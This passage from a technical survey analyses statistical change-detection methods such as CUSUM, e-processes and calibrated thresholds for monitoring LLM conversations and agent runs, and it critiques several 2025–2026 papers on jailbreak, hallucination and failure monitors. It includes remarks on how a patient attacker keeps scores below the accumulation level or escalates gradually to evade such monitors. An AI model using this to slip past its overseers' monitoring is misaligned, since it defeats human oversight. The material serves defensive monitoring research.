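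The bound is conservative because sums from different starting turns overlap. Standard approximations for this example put the true false-alarm rate below 1% at h = 6, and h = 4 is enough to keep it within 5%. The table compares these thresholds with a limit on single scores.

| Alarm rule | False alarms in 20 harmless turns | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One score reaches 2.8 | 5% | 28 turns |
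| W_t reaches 6 | below 1% | 12 turns |
| W_t reaches 4 | about 4% | 8 turns |

If harm begins at turn 11 of a 20-turn episode, the rule for single scores catches it 31% of the time, while CUSUM with h = 4 catches it well over half the time. CUSUM's advantage disappears when harm is obvious. If harmful scores averaged 4 instead of 1, a limit of 2.8 on single scores would catch 88% of episodes at the first harmful turn.

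A developer can set h without these formulas by applying the calibration rules for the highest score to the highest W_t of each harmless episode. If p_0 and p_1 are wrong, the monitor will detect harm more slowly, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how fast any rule can be in the worst case. He took the average delay for the least favourable onset and the least favourable scores before it. Among all rules that run for at least γ harmless turns on average before a false alarm, this worst-case delay is at least about

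log γ / D,

where D is the average of log L_t over harmful turns, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result, that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every γ. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) also covers a less pessimistic criterion by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the scores before the onset instead of assuming the worst ones. Shiryaev's rule has its own optimality result. If the onset really follows the assumed probabilities, an alarm at a fixed value of c_t gives the smallest average delay for a given chance of a premature alarm.

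Lorden's formula is accurate only for large γ. For small γ it is a useful benchmark, but the actual delay can be shorter than the minimum it gives. In the example, D is 0.5 and CUSUM with h = 4 runs for about 340 harmless turns on average before a false alarm, so γ is about 340. The formula gives a minimum delay of (log 340)/0.5, or about 12 turns, but CUSUM takes only about 8.

All of these results assume independent scores, known distributions and an abrupt change. Conversations violate all three assumptions because prefixes overlap, nobody knows how the next attack will score, and a patient user can raise the danger gradually. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each observation given everything before it. The likelihood ratio then compares how probable the new score is, given that history, with and without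 a change. If the conditional distributions are correct, the bound m·e^(−h) still holds, because the expected value of the product of the ratios is still 1. But learning these distributions is much harder than fitting two bell curves.

### Endless streams and short episodes

The classical theory measures false alarms by the *average run length*, the mean number of harmless turns before a false alarm. This measure suits an endless stream, such as all of a deployed model's traffic. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm in any such stream, so one can limit only how often this happens.

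For short episodes, the average run length can be misleading. A rule that raises an alarm at turn 1 half of the time and at turn 2,000 otherwise has an average run length of about 1,000, but it flags half of all harmless conversations at the first turn. If false alarms occur at a steady rate, the episode false-alarm rate over m turns is about 1 − e^(−m/γ), where γ is the average run length. Keeping that rate to 5% over 20 turns requires a γ of about 390.

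Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, limit the probability of any false alarm before a fixed horizon. When the horizon is the end of an episode, this probability is the episode false-alarm rate. They also replace the average delay with a *latency*, a number of turns that the delay exceeds only with a small chosen probability. Latency is a better measure for conversations because an alarm that comes too late is as bad as none.

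The length of a conversation is usually unknown in advance. For this case, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, propose a CUSUM threshold that rises with the logarithm of time. A simple schedule of this kind is

h(t) = log(t(t+1)/α).

A sum that starts at turn k then causes a false alarm with probability at most α/(k(k+1)). Over all k, these probabilities add up to at most α, however long the episode lasts. With α = 5%, the threshold is 3.7 at turn 1, 6.0 at turn 4 and 9.0 at turn 20. In the example with bell curves, not knowing the episode's length therefore adds about six turns of delay late in a 20-turn episode.

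*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) judges a rule by its chance of raising an alarm within a set number of turns after the change, which also suits conversations that may soon end. But it still limits false alarms through the average run length, so its optimal rule doesn't directly satisfy a false-alarm budget per episode.

### Accumulation cannot replace a signal

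If harmful turns score exactly like harmless ones, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the sum never changes. Weak signals also take disproportionately long to detect. If harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, each harmful turn adds, on average, half the square of the distance between their means. Reducing that distance from 1 to 0.5 raises the delay at h = 6 from 12 turns to 48, which is longer than many conversations.

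An attacker can also stay below the level at which evidence accumulates. A monitor tuned for harmful scores with a mean of 1 subtracts 0.5 at every turn, so if a user keeps the average score at 0.4, the sum drifts downwards however long the conversation runs. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), which applies CUSUM to slow prompt injections, refers to this limitation in its title. It describes its system as a monitor of whole trajectories rather than a detector with a calibrated false-alarm rate.

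CUSUM counts the same evidence repeatedly when each score already covers the whole prefix. A suspicious request at turn 3 also affects the scores at turns 4, 5 and 6, and CUSUM counts it each time. If a monitor gives the correct q_t, the new evidence at turn t is the change in its log-odds since the previous turn. These changes add up to the latest log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate, so their running sum adds no information beyond q_t.

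DART, the monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), measures how far the model's activations move along a chosen direction at each step of an agent's run. It adds these movements without a reset, so the total is the distance from the starting point along that direction. The threshold is a quantile of the totals in benign runs, which limits the episode false-alarm rate only if the quantile is taken over each run's highest total.

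Harmless movements can add up too, because ordinary tool use also shifted the activations along DART's original direction. Removing only the average benign movement from that direction gave an AUROC of 0.75, and removing one further pattern of benign variation raised it to 0.91. This large gain came from improving the score, since the method of adding scores stayed the same.

### SafeDream on multi-turn jailbreaks

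SafeDream, the jailbreak monitor of Yan and colleagues, combines CUSUM with simulated futures. After each user message, a small network reads the activations of the monitored model, Qwen2.5-7B, and gives a risk score between 0 and 1. The running sum is

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log(s_t/(1−s_t)) − κ),

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If W_t is high but still below the threshold, the monitor simulates eight continuations of three turns with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. It raises an early alarm if the attack messages push the simulated sum much higher than the harmless ones do.

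On three sets of multi-turn jailbreaks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first complied, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it again on the largest set:

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
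| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

The simulated futures clearly help, because removing them made all three results worse. The case for CUSUM is weaker. Yan and colleagues credit it with suppressing false alarms, but removing it also let the monitor catch more attacks and catch them earlier. Lowering the alarm threshold would likewise raise false alarms and produce more and earlier detections. The two versions would have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate to show whether CUSUM improves the monitor or just makes it less likely to raise an alarm. The paper gives no rule for choosing the alarm threshold.

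SafeDream's choice of κ could cause more false alarms in longer conversations. Textbook CUSUM subtracts a value between the harmless and harmful averages, so the sum drifts downwards while nothing is wrong. SafeDream subtracts the harmless average itself, which removes this drift. In the example with bell curves, subtracting 0 instead of 0.5 at h = 6 would shorten the average time to a false alarm from about 2,500 turns to about 50. The effect is probably small in the largest test set, where conversations average only about five turns, but it would not be small in an agent run with hundreds of steps.

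The reported false-alarm rates may also underestimate those in real traffic. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and Yan and colleagues regenerated every conversation in which any of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. This filtering leaves out harmless conversations that look dangerous, such as the novelist's.

### The onset of hallucinations

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats each token of a response as a turn and looks for the first token that human annotators marked as hallucinated, meaning the source documents don't support it. Hallucinations here are false or unsupported claims, not harmful content. The test set has 943 responses with a hallucination and 1,757 without. Hallucinations last about 11 tokens on average.

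Each token has 33 features, such as the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its words. Itkin estimates that these features provide 3.5 units of evidence per hallucinated token. For an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of (log 100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. This figure is rough because the average run length is only 100, and Itkin treats it as an order of magnitude.

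A CUSUM that models the features as bell curves took about 41 tokens. Itkin's learned version replaces the likelihood ratio with the output of a recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order and remembers earlier ones. For each token, the method takes the network's log-odds, subtracts a reference value halfway between the averages for faithful and hallucinated tokens, and adds the result to a running sum.

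| Detector, at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Average delay when it detects | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM has the shortest average delay, but it also misses the most onsets, and the average covers only the onsets it catches. If every miss counts as the longest possible delay, the detectors' average delays range from 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes 12.9 of the 19.3 tokens saved over the linear classifier to a better score for each token, and 4.5 to adding up the evidence.

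The budget of one false alarm per 100 tokens is very loose, because a harmless response of about 120 tokens would average more than one. Itkin considered a limit per response but rejected it because the theory applies to single tokens and such a limit would be about 120 times stricter. That is a fair reason when comparing detectors with Lorden's formula, but a product that stops a response at the first alarm couldn't use this setting.

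The many false alarms probably also explain some of the misses, because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. At a steady rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens, 45% of responses would have triggered an alarm by token 60. The learned CUSUM's detection rate rises from 19% to 32% as the budget tightens from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200. A stricter budget normally lowers detection, so a drop in premature alarms is a plausible cause of the rise.

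Recalibrating the scores hardly helped. The network's output captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token. Temperature scaling doesn't change this figure, because it multiplies every log-odds by the same constant and the threshold scales with them. Isotonic regression raised the figure by 12%. Accurate probabilities therefore matter much less to a CUSUM alarm than a score that separates the two kinds of token.

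### Adversarial prompts and a threshold tuned for F1

Some jailbreaks append an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for the point in a prompt where such a string begins. Their score is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They express this score relative to the median and spread of the entropy over the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) and add up the deviations with CUSUM.

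The test used 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that average predictability did not distinguish them. On Llama 2 7B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for the best detector based on predictability within short windows. Using only the highest single-token entropy, with no accumulation, gave an AUROC of 0.71. This last comparison is better evidence for accumulation than the SafeDream comparison, because both scores use the same signal and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

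Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the alarm threshold to maximise F1, not to meet a false-alarm budget. On a separate set of 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, the threshold with the best F1 caught 84% of the attacks but also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. In traffic where 1% of prompts are attacks, only about 3 in 100 alarms would be correct. The threshold could flag so many harmless prompts and still have the best F1 because about half of the test prompts were attacks, so a false alarm lowered F1 little compared with a missed attack.

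Like SafeDream, the main version subtracts only the baseline, so the sum has no built-in downward drift. Another version adds half a unit of spread at every token and had a higher F1 on all six models tested. But this addition tends to make the sum grow even when nothing changes, so long prompts score higher because of their length. Comparing this version with a detector that only counts tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from length.

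F1 also fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 on average when the threshold came from some attack methods and the test used another. This drop exaggerates the decline in detection, because each test contained far fewer attacks than harmless prompts, which lowers F1 even if the detector works equally well. The window-based detectors did slightly better, at 0.47 to 0.51. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't claim that the optimality theorems apply, since entropy is not a likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens depend strongly on each other.

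A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for choosing when to run a check that takes more compute. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only prompts with a high CUSUM value to Llama Guard. This cut calls by 42% with no loss in F1. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a similar setup for failed agent tasks, in which CUSUM tracks how surprising an agent's behaviour is and a judge model is the second stage.

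### Conversations without a clean reference period

Some monitors learn what is normal from the first turns of the episode. This fails if the trouble starts at turn 1. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested monitors on 100-turn dialogues in which a model keeps track of something like a budget or a warehouse and answers one question per turn. In these tests, a failure is a wrong answer, not harm.

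All three models answered about 60% of the questions correctly in turns 1 to 5, but only about 10% from turn 21 on. Accuracy fell even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. When the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, its accuracy in those dialogues stayed between 82% and 86% over turns 21 to 100.

Şenol planned to set the alarm thresholds on dialogues of constant difficulty, in which nothing was supposed to change. But accuracy collapsed in these too, so in most configurations no accuracy threshold met the 5% false-alarm target. The main monitor also averaged over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, long after the collapse.

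Estimating p_0 from other, healthy conversations can solve part of this problem, because CUSUM then allows for a change at turn 1. In Şenol's experiment, the dialogues with correct summaries could have supplied this reference. But a deployed monitor doesn't know which answers are right, so it also needs a signal that changes when accuracy falls. The signals Şenol tried were poor substitutes for accuracy. In one model, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong state and kept reasoning from it consistently, so a CUSUM set to detect a fall in similarity would have stayed at zero.

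Even when the right answers are available, one conversation contains little evidence. Şenol calculates that accuracy has to fall by about 0.24, from 0.8, for a single check of a 20-turn average to detect the drop 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. In simulations with the actual detectors, which check at every turn, the drop had to be about 0.5 to be detected within 33 turns. Averaging over six dialogues at the same turn reduced this to 0.2, and averaging over 18 reduced it to 0.1.

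Şenol therefore recommends monitoring across conversations. That works for a fault that many conversations share, such as a model that loses track after 20 turns, but it can't identify the one conversation in which a user is leading the model towards a phishing email.

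## When does a probability give a threshold that is valid at every turn?

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, tests whether everything seen so far is better explained by the episode being harmful or harmless. CUSUM is instead used to detect the turn at which an episode changes. Per-turn probabilities are closely related to Wald's test because they also concern whether the whole episode is harmful. This relation gives a threshold that keeps false alarms within a budget however long the episode lasts, but only if the probabilities take the whole history into account.

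### Betting against a harmless episode

The test follows the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far,

M_t = p(s_1, …, s_t | harmful) / p(s_1, …, s_t | harmless),

which starts at M_0 = 1. (It is unrelated to M, the highest score in an episode.) Wald's test has two limits. It declares the episode harmful when M_t reaches the upper limit and harmless when M_t falls to the lower one, and otherwise it waits for another score. A safety monitor can drop the lower limit, because a conversation that looks harmless at turn 5 still needs watching at turn 6.

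Suppose every turn has a 60% chance of a high score if the episode is harmful and a 20% chance if it is harmless, whatever the earlier scores were. A high score then triples M_t, and a low score halves it. In a harmless episode, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The average is also 1 with other numbers, because weighting each ratio by the probability of its score in harmless episodes cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities for harmful episodes, which add up to 1. The scores may depend on one another, as long as both probabilities are conditional on the earlier scores.

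In a harmless episode, M_t therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If she stops as soon as she has $20, she still has at most $1 on average, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. In general, for a harmless episode,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any turn) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality. According to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009), Jean Ville introduced martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis and emphasised this betting interpretation. An alarm at M_t ≥ 20 limits the episode false-alarm rate to 5% for episodes of any length, and it needs no calibration set if both distributions are known.

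The argument requires only that M_t is never negative and that, in a harmless episode, its expected value is at most 1 under any stopping rule that doesn't look ahead. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an *e-process* by the second property. Ville's inequality covers every e-process, so other e-processes can replace the likelihood ratio as the measure of evidence.

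The threshold 1/α is usually stricter than necessary. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) attributes this mainly to overshoot, since M_t tends to jump past 1/α instead of landing on it. If scores follow the earlier bell curves, with a mean of 0 in harmless turns and 1 in harmful ones, and a harmful episode is harmful from the start, a standard approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.8% for a threshold of 20. A threshold of about 11 would be enough for 5%.

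De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derive an exact formula for this slack. The formula also limits how many false alarms can come late. If 10% of harmful episodes would still be below a threshold of 20 after 50 turns, at most 10%/20 = 0.5% of harmless episodes can raise their first alarm after that point. A developer who knows the two distributions can therefore simulate 50 turns and get a guarantee for episodes of any length.

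### From evidence to probability

Bayes' theorem connects M_t to the probability of harm given all the scores so far:

q_t/(1−q_t) = M_t · π/(1−π).

The probability q_t reaches λ exactly when M_t reaches λ(1−π)/((1−λ)π). By Ville's inequality, the chance that a harmless episode ever reaches q_t ≥ λ is therefore at most

π(1−λ) / (λ(1−π)).

Counting episodes gives the same result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes are harmful and the monitor raises an alarm at q_t ≥ 0.5. If the probabilities are correct, at least half of the alarms are correct. At most 50 alarms can be correct, so at most 50 can be false, which limits the false-alarm rate to 5.3% of the 950 harmless episodes. A lower detection rate lowers this limit. If the monitor catches only 60% of the harmful episodes, the false-alarm rate is at most 3.2%.

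| Base rate π | Limit at λ = 0.5 | Limit at λ = 0.9 | Lowest λ that guarantees 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.17 |

When harm is rarer, a lower threshold meets the same false-alarm budget, because correct probabilities rarely rise far above a small base rate. A reviewer may still want a higher threshold, because with a base rate of π = 1% and a threshold of λ = 0.17, as many as 83% of the alarms could be false.

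The count relies on the probabilities being correct at the moment of the alarm, even though the alarm is triggered by a high probability. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes a test of this by Rouder, who simulated 40,000 experiments and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 samples. The final odds still matched the observed frequencies. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds the condition that the prior must not depend on when sampling stops. For a monitor, the prior is the base rate, which must be that of the traffic in which the monitor runs.

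The limit applies to harmless episodes as a whole, so the false alarms can fall almost entirely on one group of users. If 5% of harmless conversations came from novelists, and their openings looked just like those of an equal number of fraudsters, a monitor with correct probabilities could flag every novelist and stay within the 5.3% limit.

### Why calibrating each turn is not enough

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 episodes are harmful. A monitor scores each turn either 0.5 or 0.026. Each turn has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 in a harmful episode and a 2.6% chance in a harmless one, independently of the other turns. At any given turn, 25 harmful and 25 harmless episodes score 0.5 on average. Of the other 950 episodes, 25 are harmful, which is 2.6%. Both scores are therefore perfectly calibrated at every turn.

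But over 20 turns, 41% of the harmless episodes reach 0.5 at least once, about eight times the limit of 5.3%, and only 11% of the alarms are correct. The limit doesn't apply because the monitor doesn't use its earlier scores. After a low score at turn 1, a high score at turn 2 should raise the probability to only 0.34, because a harmful episode had a 50% chance of showing a high score at turn 1. The drift check described earlier detects this fault without labels. After a score of 0.5, this monitor's next score averages 0.15, whereas correct probabilities would average 0.5.

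Using 1−α as the threshold is a separate mistake that can cause too many false alarms even with a single turn. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of an agent's runs have a 0.995 risk of failure and the other 1% have a risk of 0.5. The monitor outputs the exact risk for each run. An alarm at a risk of 0.99 or more wrongly flags about half of successful runs, rather than the intended 1%, because successful runs are so rare that about half of them come from the large high-risk group. With π at 99%, the limit from Ville's inequality is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the false alarm rate.

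Even for correct probabilities, a threshold of 1−α guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α only if the odds of failure, π/(1−π), are at most 1−α. If 43% of runs fail, the guarantee holds for α up to about 25%. If more than half fail, it never holds. When harm is rare, the threshold is far too strict. With π = α = 5%, the threshold of 0.95 limits false alarms to 0.3%, well below the allowed 5%, and the monitor misses harmful episodes that it could have caught.

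### E-valuator learns the ratio from labelled runs

In practice, nobody knows the two distributions of score histories. E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, estimates their ratio from labelled episodes and then calibrates the threshold to allow for errors in the estimate. In their tests, the outcome is a wrong answer, not harm. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled calibration episodes at random into two halves.
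2. On the first half, estimate the base rate π and train a separate classifier for each turn t. Its input is the scores s_1 to s_t from every episode that reached turn t, and its output is an estimated risk g_t.
3. Convert each risk into an estimated likelihood ratio, g_t/(1−g_t) · (1−π)/π.
4. On the second half, record the highest ratio in each successful episode and set the threshold on these maxima with the order-statistic rule.

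E-valuator's classifiers are logistic regressions. If an episode lasts longer than the calibration data can support, it keeps using the last classifier. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine made little difference. With only 100 labelled runs for calibration, the false-alarm and detection rates varied more between random splits.

Once the fourth step has set the threshold, the conversion in the third step does not affect the alarms. The ratio is the same increasing function of g_t at every turn, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on g_t. E-valuator therefore replaces the original score with a risk estimate based on the score history and uses one calibrated threshold. As with smoothing and CUSUM, the history can help only if the original scores are not already correct probabilities.

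Sadhuka and colleagues justify the ratio by its *log-optimality*. In episodes that fail, the true likelihood ratio has a higher expected logarithm than any other e-process, no matter when monitoring stops. This doesn't prove that E-valuator will raise alarms earlier than a calibrated threshold on the raw score, because the raw score is not an e-process and E-valuator only estimates the true ratio.

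### The comparison on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH, GSM8k and AIME) and three question-answering sets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). For the agents that use tools, Claude Haiku 3.5 output a probability of success after each tool call. For step-by-step solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, a process reward model scored each step. All the scores were fairly weak, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70. Calibration used 20% of the data, and the results are averages over 50 random splits.

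On HotpotQA, with a very loose false-alarm budget of α = 0.4, the methods gave these results:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, threshold 1−α | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw score, threshold from held-out maxima | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The method in the second row uses a randomised version of Ville's inequality, which lowers the threshold by a random factor at the final step. The lower threshold is valid for an exact e-process, but the ratios here are estimates. The method stayed within the budget on MedQA and GSM8k and exceeded it on the other four datasets. The extra alarms from the lower threshold come at the final step, too late to save any work.

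One baseline recalibrated each raw score with isotonic regression, ignoring the score history, and used a threshold of 1−α. Its false-alarm rate still exceeded the budget. This baseline made both mistakes described above, so its failure doesn't show that calibrated probabilities are useless for alarms. A fairer test would calibrate the probability on the whole score history and choose a threshold that accounts for the base rate.

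On all six datasets, E-valuator had or tied for the highest detection rate among the methods that stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate. But on HotpotQA, the raw score with a calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate of only 0.12, when 0.4 was permitted. Tied scores from the judge model are a likely reason. Choosing at random between the two raw-score thresholds in the table would catch about 55% of failures at E-valuator's false-alarm rate of 0.31. E-valuator caught 78%, so the history probably helps, unless a raw-score threshold between those two does much better than the random choice.

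E-valuator also appeared to stop failing runs sooner. On MATH with α = 0.3, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. On HotpotQA with α = 0.4, it took 3.2 steps, compared with 4.3 for the raw score with a calibrated threshold. On AIME, however, the raw score stopped failing runs earlier but caught fewer of them.

On MATH, stopping suspicious runs with E-valuator saved only slightly more tokens than skipping problems at random would. E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, which keeps 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would keep the same share and use about 86% of the tokens. E-valuator's best result on any dataset was more useful, keeping 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

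### A single threshold does about as well

Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with two monitors that apply a single threshold to the raw score. One version of E-valuator raises an alarm when the estimated ratio reaches 1/α, and the other takes its threshold from held-out maxima. For the raw-score monitors, they set one threshold with conformal risk control and the other with a stricter high-confidence rule. All four monitors received the same scores and the same calibration episodes.

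In the test on MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A process reward model from the Qwen family scored each step. Two other tests concerned harm. In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people try to get harmful replies from a model over several turns, and the episode label comes from a rating of the attack's success. At each turn, Llama Guard scored the conversation so far. FineHarm consists of single exchanges. A small model trained to detect harm token by token scored these, so each token counts as a turn.

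| Test | False alarms within budget? | Detection rate | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (wrong answers) | All except E-valuator at 1/α, for Mistral | E-valuator with held-out maxima and the high-confidence threshold about equal | Single thresholds |
| Red teaming (harm) | All | Highest for E-valuator with held-out maxima, but below 0.8 | Single thresholds |
| FineHarm (harm) | All | Highest for single thresholds, close to 1 | Single thresholds |

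The version of E-valuator with a threshold of 1/α exceeded its false-alarm budget on Mistral's solutions at α = 5% and 10%, though it also had the highest detection rate at these strict settings. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the same weakness in their Ville baseline. Ville's inequality is exact, but it doesn't correct for errors in an estimated ratio.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. FineHarm's scores came from a model trained for that task, and they separated harmful from harmless responses almost perfectly. Llama Guard had not been trained for the red-teaming conversations, and no method could make up for that. On MATH, replacing the reward model with the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words lowered the detection rate of all four monitors. This happened even with the best version of the signal, which used only the least probable word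 in each step.

When Schirmer and colleagues limited missed detections instead of false alarms, the miss rate stayed at its target. At the same target, Claude's correct solutions triggered more false alarms than Mistral's. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That share can't be the direct cause, because the false-alarm rate counts only correct solutions and the miss rate counts only wrong ones. It could matter indirectly, since Claude's few errors leave fewer examples for calibration, which requires a more cautious threshold. Claude's errors may also look more like correct solutions than Mistral's do.

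### Why the simple rule was earlier

On MATH, the single thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, and both versions of E-valuator flagged them much later. One likely reason is that a risk estimate based on the history rests on little evidence after one or two scores, so it stays near the base rate and can't cross a threshold that is the same at every turn until later. The raw score for a step, however, can jump as soon as the reward model detects an error.

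E-valuator may also learn from episode length, because its classifier for turn t trains only on episodes that reached turn t. If long solutions fail more often, the estimated risk rises late in an episode even when the scores look normal. This would produce additional detections and later alarms, as in the red-teaming test. A baseline that only counts turns would test this explanation, but neither paper includes one.

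On FineHarm, a history of scores could add little to the scores themselves. E-valuator may also have been at a disadvantage because it needs a classifier for each token position, and few responses are long enough to train the later ones. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a single threshold doesn't have this requirement.

These results don't necessarily contradict the claim of Sadhuka and colleagues that E-valuator stops failing runs earlier, because the two papers measure different things. Schirmer and colleagues divide the alarm turn by the episode's length and average only over failures that the monitor caught. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps in failing runs, but it is unclear from their definition how they count runs without an alarm. If they count those runs at full length, a monitor can lower its average by catching more failures, even if its alarms come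 later.

Suppose one monitor catches 40 of 100 ten-step failing runs at step 4, and another catches 80 of them at step 6. The first monitor is earlier on average if only the runs each one catches are counted. But the second has the better average over all failing runs, 6.8 steps versus 7.6, when uncaught runs count as ten steps. The average over all failing runs is the right measure for someone who wants to save computation. For a user who might see harmful text, the timing of each alarm and the number of runs without an alarm also matter.

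The scores also came from different process reward models, applied to solutions written by different models. The simple rule was nearly the same, since both papers tested a single high-confidence threshold on the raw score. In the test by Sadhuka and colleagues, many of E-valuator's alarms on MATH came right after the first step, so the first score must already have been informative about the outcome. Neither paper reports both measures of speed on the same scores, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the reward model.

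A single calibrated threshold is a better starting point than E-valuator for someone choosing a monitor now. It needs less data, it stayed within its false-alarm limit in every test by Schirmer and colleagues, and it raised alarms earlier. E-valuator is worth trying when the scores are weak or contain many ties, because the score history may add information.

### Training a monitor for the sequential test

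E-valuator uses the scores it is given, whereas *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the monitor itself to produce evidence for a betting test. The monitor stops coding agents that are likely to fail at their task, so the target is again task failure rather than harm.

Their monitor is a set of simple rules, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps". At each step, X_t = 1 if at least one rule applies and X_t = 0 if none does. The evidence after t steps is the product, over steps i = 1 to t, of

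e^(bX_i) / (1 − p + p·e^b),

where b > 0 sets the size of the bet and p is a reference rate. If the chance that a rule applies is never above p in a successful run, whatever has happened so far, each factor has an expected value of at most 1. The product is then an e-process, and an alarm at 1/α has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

The training searches for rules that apply much more often in failing runs than in successful ones. From step 50 onwards, it tracks the share of steps so far at which a rule applied. It looks for a low level that this share never exceeds in at least 90% of successful runs, and a high level that it never falls below in at least 40% of failing runs. The search aims to maximize the gap between the two levels.

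Chen and colleagues used 180 runs of an agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. A language model proposed kinds of conditions, and they expanded these to 5,356 candidates. Their search produced seven rules, with a low level of 0.68 and a high level of 0.88. They set p halfway between these levels, at 0.78. They set α at 1%, so an alarm requires evidence of 100.

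With these settings, the monitor is very slow to raise an alarm. It multiplies the evidence by only 1.07 at each step where a rule applies and by 0.77 at every other step, so the evidence grows only if rules apply at more than about 81% of steps. Even if a rule applies at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100, so no alarm is possible until 23 steps after the monitoring window opens at step 50.

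On 120 other runs, the monitor gave these results:

| | Failing runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 98 | 22 |
| Stopped | 29 (30%) | 3 (14%) |
| Continued to the end | 69 | 19 |

Stopping these runs saved 34% of all tokens. Among the runs that continued, the share of successes rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. About 91% of the stopped runs were failures, compared with 82% of all runs. With only 22 successful runs, the evidence that the monitor can distinguish successful runs from failures is weak. If it had stopped 32 of the 120 runs at random, it would have stopped three or fewer successful ones about 10% of the time.

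The false-alarm rate of 14% is consistent with the theory, because α = 1% limits only the errors of the betting test. The training also permits 10% of successful runs to exceed the low level, and the guarantee has to include these. It must also allow for Chen and colleagues having learned the rules and set the levels on the same runs. Their proof handles this by assuming that the results would change little if one run were left out. Even if they didn't change at all, the simplified bound on the false-alarm rate would be at least 36% at 95% confidence, because only 34 of the training runs were successful.

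Two of the stopped runs show how poorly the evidence can predict the outcome. In one, the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file, and the run failed. In the other, the agent had changed the faulty file permissions by step 19 and would have succeeded. At least one rule applied at every step of both runs, so the evidence was identical and both stopped at step 73. One of the rules that stayed active in the second run applies when the agent has repeated few actions, which is not really a sign of trouble.

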